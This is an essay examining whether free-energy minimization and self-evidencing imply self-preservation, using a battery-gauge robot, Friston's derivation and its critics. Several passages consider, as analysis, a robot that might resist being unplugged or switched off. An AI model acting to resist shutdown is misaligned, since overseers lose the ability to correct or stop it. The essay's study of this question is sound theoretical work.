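# Free-energy minimization, self-evidencing and the dark-room problem for artificial agents

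## Surprise, free energy and active inference

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of things that persist. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain, and over the next decade he and others extended it to anything that keeps its form while interacting with its surroundings. *The Free Energy Principle* (Ramstead, 2024) traces its spread from neuroscience to immune systems, evolution and social networks, and more recently to the design of robots and AI systems. The principle is motivated by the observation that a living body can survive in only a small share of the conditions it might meet. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026) quotes the standard textbook's example of a fish, which has to stay in water. While the fish stays there, it keeps receiving the sensations typical of a living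 fish, which are unsurprising in a technical sense.

If staying alive and avoiding surprise are linked in this way, a machine built to avoid surprise might also try to keep itself running. That depends on what the terms mean, and a robot with a battery gauge can illustrate most of them.

### Surprise

The surprise of an observation o is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to it, −ln p(o). An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero. One with a probability of a half has a surprise of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. As Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, an observation can have high surprise without the agent consciously experiencing anything, and many writers prefer the word "surprisal" for that reason.

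This model is generative, which means it describes in probabilities how hidden states produce observations. A hidden state is a condition of the body or the world that the agent must infer because it cannot observe it directly. In an example from Da Costa and colleagues, the sensation of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. A generative model combines a prior p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation, with a likelihood p(o | s), which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Their product, p(o, s), is the whole model.

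Suppose a robot's energy is either low or adequate, with prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Its gauge reads "low" with probability 0.8 when energy is low and 0.05 when energy is adequate. A "low" reading can occur in either state, so its total probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, and its surprise is 2.08 nats. An "adequate" reading has a probability of 0.875 and a surprise of 0.13 nats.

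These surprise values depend on the robot's model as well as its battery. If the same robot had a prior of 0.9 for low energy, perhaps because it learned its model while its battery was failing, the ranking would reverse, with a surprise of 0.32 nats for a "low" reading and 1.29 nats for an "adequate" one. Low surprise therefore tracks safety only if the model expects safe conditions. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes such expectations in animals to natural selection, including an innate aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar. A robot did not evolve, so its expectations have to come from a designer or from the data it learned on.

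### Free energy

Summing over two hidden states is easy, but twenty yes-or-no features of the world already make about a million combinations, and a brain or a camera-equipped robot faces far more. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, regards the exact sum as intractable and turns to approximations that machine-learning researchers developed for the same problem.

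Variational free energy is what those approximations minimize. The agent holds a probability distribution over hidden states, q(s). The literature calls this distribution the agent's beliefs, and the word implies nothing about conscious thought. Free energy scores the beliefs against the model and the current observation:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here E_q means an average over hidden states, weighted by the agent's own beliefs. The expression contains only the beliefs and the generative model, so the agent can evaluate it without first working out p(o). Rewriting p(o, s) as p(s | o) × p(o) shows what it contains:

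F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The term −ln p(o) is surprise. The next term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs q and the exact posterior p(s | o), the probabilities Bayes' rule assigns to the hidden states given the observation. The divergence is the average of ln[q(s)/p(s | o)] over the states, weighted by q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Free energy therefore never falls below surprise, and it equals surprise when the agent's beliefs are exactly right under its model.

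A robot with a bad model can hold exactly the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes under that model and still be wrong about its battery. The name "free energy" can mislead. Kenny traces it to Helmholtz free energy in physics, which has the same mathematical form, but variational free energy is a quantity of information, so a robot can lower it while draining its battery.

When the gauge reads "low", the probability that energy really is low rises, by Bayes' rule, from 0.1 to 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64. If the robot keeps its prior beliefs, the divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.64) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.36), which by coincidence is also 0.64, and free energy is 2.72 nats.

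| | Gauge reading | Belief that energy is low | Surprise | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs left at the prior | low | 0.10 | 2.08 | 0.64 | 2.72 |
| After perception | low | 0.64 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| After recharging | adequate | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

On this account, perception revises beliefs to close the gap between free energy and surprise. This lowers free energy from 2.72 to 2.08 but no further, because the surprise of a reading does not depend on q. To lower the remaining 2.08, the robot has to change the reading, which it does by recharging. (The last row scores the new reading against the original prior. A fuller model would also track how charge changes over time.) An agent can therefore fit its beliefs to its senses, or act so that its senses fit its beliefs. In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) treat this pairing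 as the principle's main addition to older theories of perception.

Da Costa and colleagues also split free energy into complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the current beliefs from the prior. Accuracy is the average log-probability that those beliefs give to the reading. Before the robot updates its beliefs, complexity is zero and accuracy is −2.72. Afterwards, complexity rises to 0.86 but accuracy improves to −1.22, so free energy falls from 2.72 to 2.08. With beliefs held fixed, complexity does not depend on the reading, so action can reduce free energy only by producing readings that the beliefs predict, which improves accuracy.

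*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) argues that minimizing free energy generally lowers an upper bound on surprise without minimizing surprise itself. The common shorthand that it minimizes surprise is therefore too strong. In the table, for example, perception cut free energy by 0.64 nats but left surprise unchanged.

Learning is another way to reduce surprise. The robotics tutorial *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) notes that minimizing free energy also adjusts the parameters of the generative model. This usually helps the model predict the world better. But a robot with a failing battery could learn to expect "low" readings, which would reduce their surprise from 2.08 towards 0.32 without changing the battery. An argument that minimizing surprise leads to self-preservation therefore has to assume that some expectations about the body are fixed.

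### Preferences and the limits of the body

In the example, the prior of 0.9 for adequate energy served both as an estimate of how things usually are and as the standard by which a "low" reading counted as bad. These two uses soon conflict. After several "low" readings in a row, the robot is almost certain that its energy is low and predicts another such reading. Under that belief, "low" has a log-probability of −0.22 and "adequate" has −1.61, so an "adequate" reading after recharging would now be more surprising than another "low" one.

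Models that plan ahead get round this with prior preferences, a separate probability distribution over outcomes that the agent plans to bring about. These preferences play the role of reward in other kinds of AI. Da Costa and colleagues describe them as an optimism bias, because the model rates preferred sensations as more likely and so favours the courses of action that lead to them. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* calls prior preferences the agent's "desires" and matches them to the goal function of its own robot controller. The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, which reflects both how well a plan fits these preferences and how much uncertainty it leaves or removes.

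Adding preferences changes what the minimum of free energy is, so two agents can both minimize free energy and otherwise have little in common. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that an agent at the minimum has only matched its model to its surroundings if it has no preferences, but has also obtained what it prefers if it has them.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent whose relevant parts are easy to tell apart. It forages on a six-by-six grid and has three needs: hunger, thirst and oxygen. Food and water relieve hunger and thirst, but drinking means going under water, which uses up oxygen. The agent cannot read its needs directly and instead receives a noisy signal for each. This sensing of the body's own state is called interoception, and a robot's battery gauge is a machine equivalent.

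How much a signal should change the agent's beliefs depends on its precision, which is the weight the agent gives the signal based on how reliable it thinks the signal is. A gauge that was right 99 times in 100 in both states would have raised the robot's probability of low energy from 0.1 to 0.92. One that was right 6 times in 10 would have raised it only to 0.14. Grimbly and colleagues can vary the precision of the thirst signal and the strength of the agent's preference for water independently. They also distinguish a preference from a prior over bodily states, because the prior expresses a belief about the body while the preference specifies what the agent wants to observe.

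Their agent dies when any of its three needs crosses a lethal boundary. Such boundaries are called viability bounds, the values of energy, temperature or some other variable beyond which an agent stops working or dies. Engineers often add a narrower band inside them. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives each internal variable of an artificial agent a preferred range and penalizes the agent for leaving it. The designer chooses this range, whereas the hardware determines the viability bound. The formula for free energy does not refer to the bound, so the bound affects behaviour only if the model or the preferences reflect it.

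### Three claims in one vocabulary

Writers use the same terms for claims about existence, brains and agent design, but evidence for one kind of claim is not automatically evidence for the others.

The free energy principle is a claim about existence. Ramstead writes that anything that remains the kind of thing it is will look to an outside observer as if it minimizes surprise or free energy, and his examples include rocks and trees as well as societies. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) put the guiding question as "if things exist, what must they do?" They liken the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. Ramstead compares it to calculus, which no experiment could refute. On both accounts, a testable theory requires a specific generative model of a particular system.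 Because the principle also covers rocks, it cannot predict that a robot will look for its charger without further premises.

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain's basic task is to predict sensory input and reduce the errors in those predictions. Measurements of neurons and behaviour can support or undermine it. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) complain that writers conflate predictive processing with active inference and misread the mathematics as a result. Evidence for predictive processing would tell us about nervous systems, but it would not show that a machine with a different architecture works the same way.

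Active inference is a way of modelling or building agents in which perception and action both minimize free energy. *The two conceptions of active inference* distinguishes active inference as an architecture for intelligent systems from active inference as a general theory of agency, and attributes much of the confusion about the term to readers who mistake one for the other. An engineer can build the architecture, run it and see whether it survives, as Grimbly and colleagues do.

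Researchers disagree about how predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle relate. The Alignment Forum's page on *Predictive processing* describes active inference as a generalization of predictive processing that adds action, and the free energy principle as a generalization of active inference to every system with a boundary. Kenny argues that active inference does not need the principle. He derives perception and action from a single divergence between the agent's predictions and its model, using standard methods and no expected free energy. If he is right, an active-inference robot that kept itself charged would be evidence about its model and preferences, but would not support the principle.

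Kenny also compares such agents with large language models, which predict text from the preceding text and the statistics of language. A biological agent predicts its sensations from its history too, but those sensations must be ones it would typically have in its steady state. This requirement ties prediction to staying alive, and training on text does not obviously supply it.

### Preserve or hide

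Minimizing surprise might lead an agent to preserve itself or to hide. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) states the hopeful reading, that an agent exists insofar as it can avoid unexpected states, which it does by minimizing free energy. Self-preservation is then a form of self-evidencing, the gathering of evidence for the model that the agent embodies. The opposing worry is what Thornton, Friston and Clark call the dark-room problem: an agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise should find a dull, unchanging place and stay there. Both readings fit the robot, because recharging lowers its 2.08 nats to 0.13, and so would jamming the gauge at "adequate".

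## The argument from existence to self-preservation

The hopeful reading, on which a machine that minimizes surprise looks after itself, rests on an argument that Friston built for living things. It starts from the bare fact that something persists:

1. A thing that persists keeps returning to a limited set of characteristic states. A fish is nearly always in water, and its blood chemistry varies only within narrow limits.
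2. Because the thing is usually in those states, they are probable for a thing of its kind, and so they have low surprise.
3. The long-run average of surprise is entropy, a measure of how widely a thing's states are spread. By staying in its characteristic states, the thing keeps its average surprise low.
4. Free energy never falls below surprise, so a thing can keep its surprise low by keeping its free energy low.
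5. Low surprise is the same as high model evidence, the statistician's term for the probability that a model gives to the data. If the thing counts as a model of its surroundings, it behaves as if it sought evidence for its own existence.

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) adds that such a system will appear to act on its world to preserve its own structure and function. In earlier versions of the argument, living systems had to minimize free energy because the sensory states of a system that did not would spread out without limit, and it could not exist. Friston found this "somewhat tautological" and reversed the argument, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy. Critics still charge that the principle is true by definition. But the reversal does make the conclusion more modest, because it now concerns how an existing system looks to an observer rather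 than what the system must do to exist.

### Testing the steps

The 2013 proof requires the system to be ergodic and to have a Markov blanket. A system is ergodic if the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value in the long run, so that this share can serve as the state's probability. Whether anything mortal meets this condition is one of several technical disputes about the derivation. A Markov blanket is a set of states through which all influence between the system's inside and outside must pass. A cell's surface may play this role. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. On his account, a candle flame has no blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern almost at once.

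Friston then splits the system's average motion at each point into two parts. One part carries the system towards states it occupies more often, and the other circulates among states it occupies equally often. He compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path. Because the internal and active states move towards more probable combinations, an observer can describe them as lowering free energy, and hence as inferring what lies outside and acting on it.

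But in this picture, a state counts as probable because the system's motion often brings it there. Saying that the system moves towards probable states describes that motion again without identifying what produces it.

Steps 2 and 3 raise a different difficulty because the meaning of "probable" changes after them. Up to step 3, the probability of a state is the share of time the system spends in it, but from step 4 on, it is the probability that a model assigns. The two can differ widely, as the robot with the battery gauge shows. Its model gives a "low" reading a probability of one in eight. If the gauge does read "low" one time in eight, the average surprise and the entropy are both 0.38 nats. If the charger becomes unreliable and the gauge reads "low" half the time, average surprise under the old model rises to 1.11 nats, while the entropy of the readings is 0.69. If the battery then fails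 for good, with just enough charge left to run the gauge, every reading is "low". Entropy drops to zero because the readings no longer vary, but surprise under the old model is 2.08 nats at every reading.

The ruined robot is the most predictable of the three when judged by the states it actually occupies. Low entropy indicates survival only if someone has already specified that those states belong to a working robot. For organisms, defenders build this specification into the definition of the system. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, equate an organism's phenotype with the states in which it is typically found. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* similarly defines living as revisiting certain characteristic states, and merely being as occupying them. This is reasonable for a fish, because biologists can identify its kind independently,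 but a newly built robot has no natural history they could use to do the same.

Step 4 holds in only one direction. Keeping free energy low keeps surprise low, but a thing whose surprise stays low need not have any beliefs, and without beliefs it has no free energy of its own to reduce. Corcoran and colleagues accept something close to this in a footnote, where they write that a system may fit the description without carrying out any such computation. They leave open whether the principle is a useful way of predicting behaviour or a claim about what happens inside the system.

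### Self-evidencing

The term "self-evidencing", which names the behaviour in step 5, comes from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. In 1965 he called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is also an indispensable part of the only evidence for it. Hohwy borrowed the term in *The self-evidencing brain*, which first appeared in 2014, and illustrates it with an example adapted from Peter Lipton. A householder sees a footprint in the snow and concludes that a burglar has been about. The burglar explains the footprint, which is also the householder's reason for believing there was a burglar.

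This circle is usually harmless, but it becomes vicious when someone doubts the evidence itself. If a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, the householder needs independent evidence to answer, because the belief in a burglar rests on the footprint.

Hohwy finds the same circle in the brain. The brain's model of the world explains sensory input and gains support by explaining it. The brain can also seek out input that its model will be able to explain, as when the householder, already expecting a burglar, walks to the window to check for prints. Hohwy then counts this support as evidence that the agent exists, arguing that the agent would not exist unless the input it explains occurred. He quotes Friston, who makes the same point on the condition that "we regard the agent as a model of its world".

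Evidence for a model helps an agent persist only if what the model predicts is also what the agent needs. A footprint makes it more likely that there is a burglar, but it doesn't help the burglar stay free. For a fish, what the model predicts and what the fish needs are largely the same. But a weather-forecasting program can gather excellent evidence for its model of the atmosphere without making it any more likely that someone will run it tomorrow.

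The robot can be deceived in a way that parallels the hoax. If its gauge jams at "adequate", the robot collects perfect evidence that it is well charged until it stops. It cannot check the gauge against its belief about the battery, because that belief came from the gauge. It would need another source, such as the speed of its wheels. Hohwy accepts the general point and draws the sceptical conclusion that the brain cannot independently check its sensory input as a whole.

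Hohwy's later book, *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), turns the idea into a general method. Researchers on what he calls the "low road" study one phenomenon after another and ask whether prediction explains it. Hohwy takes the "high road", which derives self-evidencing from an analysis of what it is for a self-organizing thing to exist. Because the analysis is meant to cover every such thing, he writes that it would make no sense to say that some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not.

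In the book, Hohwy also clarifies that the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers primarily to the circle of model and evidence. He distinguishes this from an agent's representation of itself, which he locates in the part of its model that covers causes originating within it. An agent could therefore be self-evidencing without having any idea of itself to protect. He also argues that value and ethics cannot arise from self-evidencing alone, although he thinks it leaves room for them. On the high road, then, we cannot infer from the fact that a robot is self-evidencing whether it would resist being switched off.

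### A description, a norm or a drive

The conclusion of the argument can be read in at least three ways. Read as a description, it means that things which have lasted are found in the states typical of their kind. Read as a norm, it is conditional advice that a thing of this kind will last only if it stays within certain limits. The slogan "avoid surprises and you will last longer", from Thornton, Friston and Clark's paper on the dark room, has this form. Read as a drive, it means that the thing has an internal mechanism that steers it away from whatever would end it. Only a drive would make a robot go to its charger unprompted or resist a person reaching for its off switch.

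Corcoran and colleagues move from a norm to a description to a drive within a few pages. They begin with the norm that organisms must keep their internal dynamics stable to survive. They then infer a description, that an organism will spend its time in a small set of states. Finally, they write that even single-celled organisms "expect" those states, abstractly and without consciousness, and will strive to bring them about. This last claim attributes a drive to organisms, so it needs separate support.

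Even a stone fits the description. It stays solid, cool and much the same shape for thousands of years, so these states are highly probable for it. A norm also applies to it, since it will last only if it stays below its melting point. But the stone does nothing to keep itself cool when lava approaches.

A thermostat acts by switching on the heating when the room falls below the set temperature, and one could call the setting a prediction and the shortfall an error. But it regulates the room. If someone set the dial to a temperature that would damage the thermostat's own circuits, it would heat the room to that point if the boiler were strong enough.

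The robot comes closest, because its operation depends on the variable it regulates, but its survival does not show what it is built to do. Suppose two robots both run for a year without stopping. The first expects "adequate" battery readings and drives to its charger whenever the gauge shows "low". The second has no expectations about its battery, and a technician charges it every night. An observer who recorded only their states would find both robots nearly always charged and moving. The same description and the same norm apply to both, but only the first robot keeps running when the technician goes on holiday.

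So persistence alone is weak evidence of a drive, and I would put it weaker for machines than for animals.

An animal mostly has to keep itself alive, and natural selection has removed lineages whose expectations let them starve. People keep machines running by charging them, repairing them and paying for the electricity. To infer a drive for self-preservation from a robot's survival, one would have to show that its model includes an expectation that the robot will keep operating, that learning cannot erase this expectation, and that the expectation controls what the robot does.

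### Nave's objection: living things rebuild themselves

In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) considers even the robot that finds its own charger decisively different from an animal. Her main example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, near Reading, which holds the network at a steady 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, the centre calls on reserves such as the Dinorwig hydroelectric station in Wales, and when supply exceeds demand, it lowers prices. AI forecasts increasingly let it act in advance. The centre also runs on electricity, so its own operation depends on keeping the voltage within limits. If it failed for long enough, its backup generators would run out and it would stop.

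Nave replies that losing power stops only the centre's activity. The centre's silicon and copper stay intact, and the same machine resumes when the current returns. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane break down all the time, and its metabolism rebuilds them from matter and energy taken in from outside. If the supply stops, the structure falls apart and there is soon nothing left to restart. The bacterium's existence depends on its activity, and a list of variables that stay within limits does not capture that dependence.

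Nave traces the omission to the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who defined survival as the stability of certain essential variables. Ashby accepted that, on this definition, a pendulum coming to rest and an organism adapting to its surroundings differ only in complexity. Nave reads the free energy principle as a revival of this view in statistical language. She thinks its defenders face an unattractive choice between treating talk of goals as a convenient way to describe complicated machinery and attributing goals to pendulums.

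Nave's alternative is constraint closure, an idea she takes from Montévil, Moreno and Mossio. A constraint here is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy, such as the membrane that holds a cell's contents together. Closure means that the constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. For example, the membrane keeps the enzymes in place, and the enzymes speed up reactions that supply material for the membrane. Nave argues that only a system organized this way has its own existence as the goal of its operations.

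The objection also applies to step 1. Organisms change what they can do, sometimes in ways nobody could have listed beforehand, so Nave doubts that a fixed set of characteristic states defines them. Nave's later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), extends the case against a principle that requires a living system to maintain the same most likely pattern of activity. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) reach a similar view from theoretical biology, arguing that a degree of disorganization allows living systems to reorganize in new ways.

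Defenders have several replies, one of which is to grade systems by how sophisticated their inference is. Corcoran and colleagues reserve "cognition" for systems that can detach themselves from the present and consider what would happen under other circumstances. Nave discusses a similar proposal by Friston, Wiese and Hobson, which separates genuine agents from things that merely behave as if they were inferring. She objects that this makes the line between life and non-life a matter of degree and convenience. A control centre with better forecasts would move up the scale even though it would still not rebuild any of its transistors.

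Another reply appeals to the circulating part of the motion in Friston's proof, which carries a system among equally probable states. Friston conceded in 2013 that low entropy is not enough to characterize life, since living things act on their surroundings and a petrified stone does not, and he suggested that this circulation might do so. Nave objects that the water cycle and planetary orbits also involve circulation.

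Defenders can also say that they never overlooked self-production. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* says that life has mechanisms that use energy from the environment to generate, maintain and repair its boundaries. *The Markov blankets of life* describes organisms as constantly working to preserve their unity. Ramstead and colleagues contrast organisms with a lightning bolt, which destroys the difference in charge that produced it. These passages make the principle compatible with Nave's facts, but the facts come from biology, and steps 1 to 5 do not depend on them. Hohwy recommends Nave's book as a counterpart to his own, but says that the published criticisms do not sway him and leaves most of the detailed answers to journal articles.

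Nave is right that the argument from existence does not distinguish a self-maintaining organism from a stable mechanism. It is less clear that rebuilding is the right criterion for distinguishing them, because some bacteria form spores that shut down almost all metabolism and revive years later, much like a machine that stops when the power fails and restarts when it returns.

Nave's criterion also does not settle how an artificial agent will behave. She writes that installing the largest language models in the control centre would not make the centre care about anything. If so, software that people can stop and restart from stored files has no existence at stake in her sense. But a robot with a fixed preference for a full battery would still drive to its charger, and might still get in the way of someone trying to unplug it, even if the goal did not really belong to the robot.

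### Organisms that court danger

Daredevils pose a more direct problem because they are living things that seem not to preserve themselves. Some people do acrobatics on the balcony railings of high-rise buildings or copy dangerous stunts from social media without training. They aren't driven to it by hunger or predators, and it has no obvious biological benefit. If living things are built to avoid surprising and harmful states, this behaviour needs explaining.

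Other animals take mortal risks in ways that are typical of their species. Male praying mantises mate with females that may eat them. Workers of some ant species rupture their own bodies in territorial fights, releasing a sticky irritant that kills or repels rivals. A defender can say that such behaviour is characteristic of the species and therefore unsurprising, but then the defender must accept that a characteristic state can be fatal. Human daredevils are harder to explain this way, since what they do is unusual for their species and often new to them.

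The principle has three tentative defences. The first is that daredevils have faulty priors. Someone who has only watched a stunt on video has seen the excitement but felt none of the pain or the racing heart, so they underestimate the danger. The second is that the stunt is a way of gaining information. A motorcyclist who wants to know whether he can clear a canyon could ask a physicist to calculate it, but making the jump would reduce his uncertainty about his own ability more than anything else.

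The third reply explains why some people take ever greater risks by citing low levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and reward. These people may need stronger stimulation than others to find an activity rewarding. As they get used to a stunt, it stops delivering the thrill their model predicts, which creates a prediction error. They can remove the error by accepting that the stunt has become dull, or by leaving off the safety harness so that the thrill matches the prediction again.

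To explain how a daredevil could be minimizing free energy, each reply weakens the link between minimizing free energy and staying alive. If the canyon jump is the plan that best reduces the rider's uncertainty, then an agent can follow the principle and die as a result. Most people are protected by the content of their expectations, including an accurate sense of what a fall would do to them.

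## What the mathematics says about systems that can die

Friston's 2013 proof assigns each state of a system a long-run probability and describes the system as moving towards its more probable states. This is awkward for systems that can die, because they spend most of the long run dead. A mouse lives for about two years, so its probable states in the long run are those of a dead mouse. The proof also has gaps, unrelated to mortality, that bear on whether a persisting system minimizes anything at all.

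### A boundary and a steady state

The proof starts from an equation of motion, dx/dt = f(x) + ω, where x lists every variable of the system and its surroundings, and f is the rate at which those variables would change without the random noise ω. For a robot's controller, the room and the battery's charge are external states, the gauge reading is sensory, the motor commands are active and the memory contents are internal.

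The term "Markov blanket" has two meanings in this setting. One is causal, and requires all influence between the memory and the outside to pass through the sensors and motors. The other is statistical. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the sensory and active states together, the long-run distribution must satisfy

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Someone who knew the robot's present readings and motor commands would then learn nothing new about the room by inspecting its memory. A robot that remembers where it saw the charger ten minutes ago fails this demanding condition, because its memory contains information about the room that its present readings lack.

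The proof also requires a steady state, in which the probability distribution over x no longer changes although x keeps moving. Friston can then write the motion as f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x) is surprise under the steady-state distribution. The Γ term is the drift towards more probable states, which offsets the spreading caused by the noise, and the Q term is the circulation. Friston then replaces surprise with free energy to get from this equation to inference, and most of the technical dispute is about that replacement.

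### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked the proof against linear systems small enough to solve exactly and found that neither the causal nor the statistical definition of a Markov blanket implies the other. One system had four variables (internal, external, sensory and active), and every influence that the causal definition allows between them had a strength of −2/3. The internal and external variables never acted on each other directly, but they stayed correlated even with the sensory and active variables held fixed, because disturbances travelled round the loop. Another system met the statistical condition despite small direct influences between inside and outside.

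Biehl and colleagues then examined the free energy lemma, which is the basis for the talk of inference. According to the lemma, the internal states encode a belief about the outside, and the system's own motion reduces the free energy of that belief. They found systems that have a blanket in both senses but for which no such belief exists. In other systems a suitable belief exists but can be arbitrarily far from the exact posterior. The 2013 proof relied on the inference that the divergence between belief and posterior must be at its minimum of zero because its slope is zero. But a divergence with zero slope everywhere is constant, and its value need not be zero.

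Biehl and colleagues leave open whether someone can repair the proof, and they say that their results do not affect work that assumes a free-energy-minimizing agent from the start. An engineer who programs a robot to minimize free energy does not need the lemma, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer from a robot's persistence that it must already be minimizing free energy.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), accepting some of the observations but denying that any of them defeats the principle. They restricted the principle to systems whose blanket holds in both senses and arises because no variable responds to all the others, a condition they admitted early versions left out. They argued that the size of the divergence does not matter, because adding a constant to a function does not change its gradient, but conceded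 that nothing guarantees a constant divergence. They located the beliefs in the average internal state for a given blanket state, so inference appears only on average.

They also write that the principle is only that self-organization can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference, not that it minimizes variational free energy. This claim is much weaker than the argument from existence, which requires that things that persist keep their free energy low. Biehl and colleagues regard the version with average internal states as a different proposal, which their counterexamples do not refute. But they doubt that it attributes beliefs to the right variables. The average internal state is a function of the sensory and active states, so whatever it encodes about the outside is already present in the blanket.

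Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found very few systems that meet the conditions. They studied noisy linear systems with weak interactions, the simplest kind that can show the required behaviour. Exact blankets appeared only for special combinations of parameters. In the strictest version of the conditions, neighbouring groups of variables also had to influence each other equally strongly, and some links had to be absent. In a robot, the battery gauge would then have to affect the battery as much as the battery affects the gauge, and the motors could not act directly on the room. But living things and robots depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings.

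Even where the conditions hold, Aguilera and colleagues object to how the derivation uses averages. Suppose a robot's thermometer reads 20 degrees twice, once in a room that is warming and once in a room that is cooling at the same speed. The average rate of change for that reading is zero, although the temperature was changing both times. The derivation ties free energy to such averages, which discard how the system reached its present reading. In simulations, a variable that strictly followed the average flow wandered off at random, while the actual variable did not. In a two-variable example, the system spiralled in towards its resting point while the average flow pointed away from that point.

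Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agreed that the critique had exposed an ambiguity in earlier papers about how a system's most likely state moves. They disputed its treatment of surprise and free energy, especially its account of where each reaches its minimum. Some defenders grant that the principle's foundations were unfinished. Da Costa, who co-wrote the reply to Biehl and colleagues, recalls in his thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) that as a student he came to see the principle as a physicist's intuition that had not yet been made rigorous.

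Falling back on averages weakens the account of self-preservation, because a statement about the average of many trajectories can be true even when a particular robot drives down the stairs.

### When the long run is death

Both sides assume a steady state, so none of these exchanges depends on mortality. In their published reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) described this assumption as a stipulation and took persistent existence to imply a steady-state distribution. A small example shows what happens when the system can die.

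An agent is fed, hungry or dead. At each step, a fed agent stays fed with probability 0.8 and turns hungry with probability 0.2. A hungry agent finds food with probability 0.5, stays hungry with probability 0.4 and dies with probability 0.1. Dead agents stay dead. An agent that starts fed lives for 40 steps on average, and one that starts hungry lives for 35.

The table follows an agent that starts out fed. Each cell gives the probability of a state and, in brackets, its surprise in nats.

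| State | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run | Among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 0.59 (0.53) | 0.056 (2.88) | 0 (infinite) | 0.74 (0.30) |
| Hungry | 0.21 (1.58) | 0.020 (3.94) | 0 (infinite) | 0.26 (1.35) |
| Dead | 0.20 (1.59) | 0.924 (0.08) | 1 (0) | 0 (infinite) |

From step 23 on, "dead" is the most probable state. In the long run it has all the probability, so being dead has zero surprise and being alive has infinite surprise. This distribution is a valid steady state. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) suggests reading a system's steady-state distribution as preferences that the system looks as if it tries to bring about, and on that reading this agent looks as if it is trying to die.

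The last column counts only the agents that are still alive. Their shares settle at 0.74 fed and 0.26 hungry, because a population with those shares loses 2.6 per cent of its members at each step and keeps the same proportions. Statisticians call these stable shares a quasi-stationary distribution. Under this distribution, death is infinitely surprising and hunger is more surprising than being fed, so an agent that avoided surprise would try to stay alive and fed.

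Both distributions follow from the same transition probabilities, which don't favour either one. Self-preservation follows only if the agent measures surprise against the survivors' distribution. Something outside the mathematics, such as natural selection or a designer, has to make it do so.

However, the designer cannot simply copy the survivors' distribution. It gives death zero probability and therefore infinite surprise, so any plan with some chance of death has infinite expected surprise, and the agent cannot tell a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of nine in ten. The designer can solve this by giving death a tiny probability, such as one in a million, which makes its surprise 13.8 nats. But that choice then determines how much risk the agent will accept for a meal.

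In a harsher world, the typical state of survivors can be a dangerous one. Suppose a fed agent turns hungry half the time, while a hungry one finds food with probability 0.1, stays hungry with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.1. Now 81 per cent of survivors are hungry, so being hungry has a surprise of 0.21 nats and being fed has 1.65, although only hungry agents die. An agent that simply sought the least surprising state would choose to go hungry. To avoid this, an agent with this target would have to look ahead to the deaths that hunger leads to.

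If a technician replaces each dead agent in the original example with a fed one, the system has a steady state of 0.75 fed and 0.25 hungry, almost the same shares as among survivors. But these shares describe a position that successive agents fill. Death quickly moves that position from hungry, with 1.39 nats of surprise, to fed, with 0.29. Replacement therefore keeps the position occupied without giving any occupant a reason to avoid death, which matters for machines that people routinely replace or restart.

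### Paths instead of states

Friston and his colleagues now prefer a formulation that does not assume a steady state. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) assigns probabilities to whole paths through the space of states. It assumes only that the rules of motion stay fixed over a suitably short period and that the noise is smooth and follows a bell curve. The surprise of a path is its negative log-probability, which grows with the amount of noise needed to push the system along it. The least surprising path is the one the system takes when the noise is zero.

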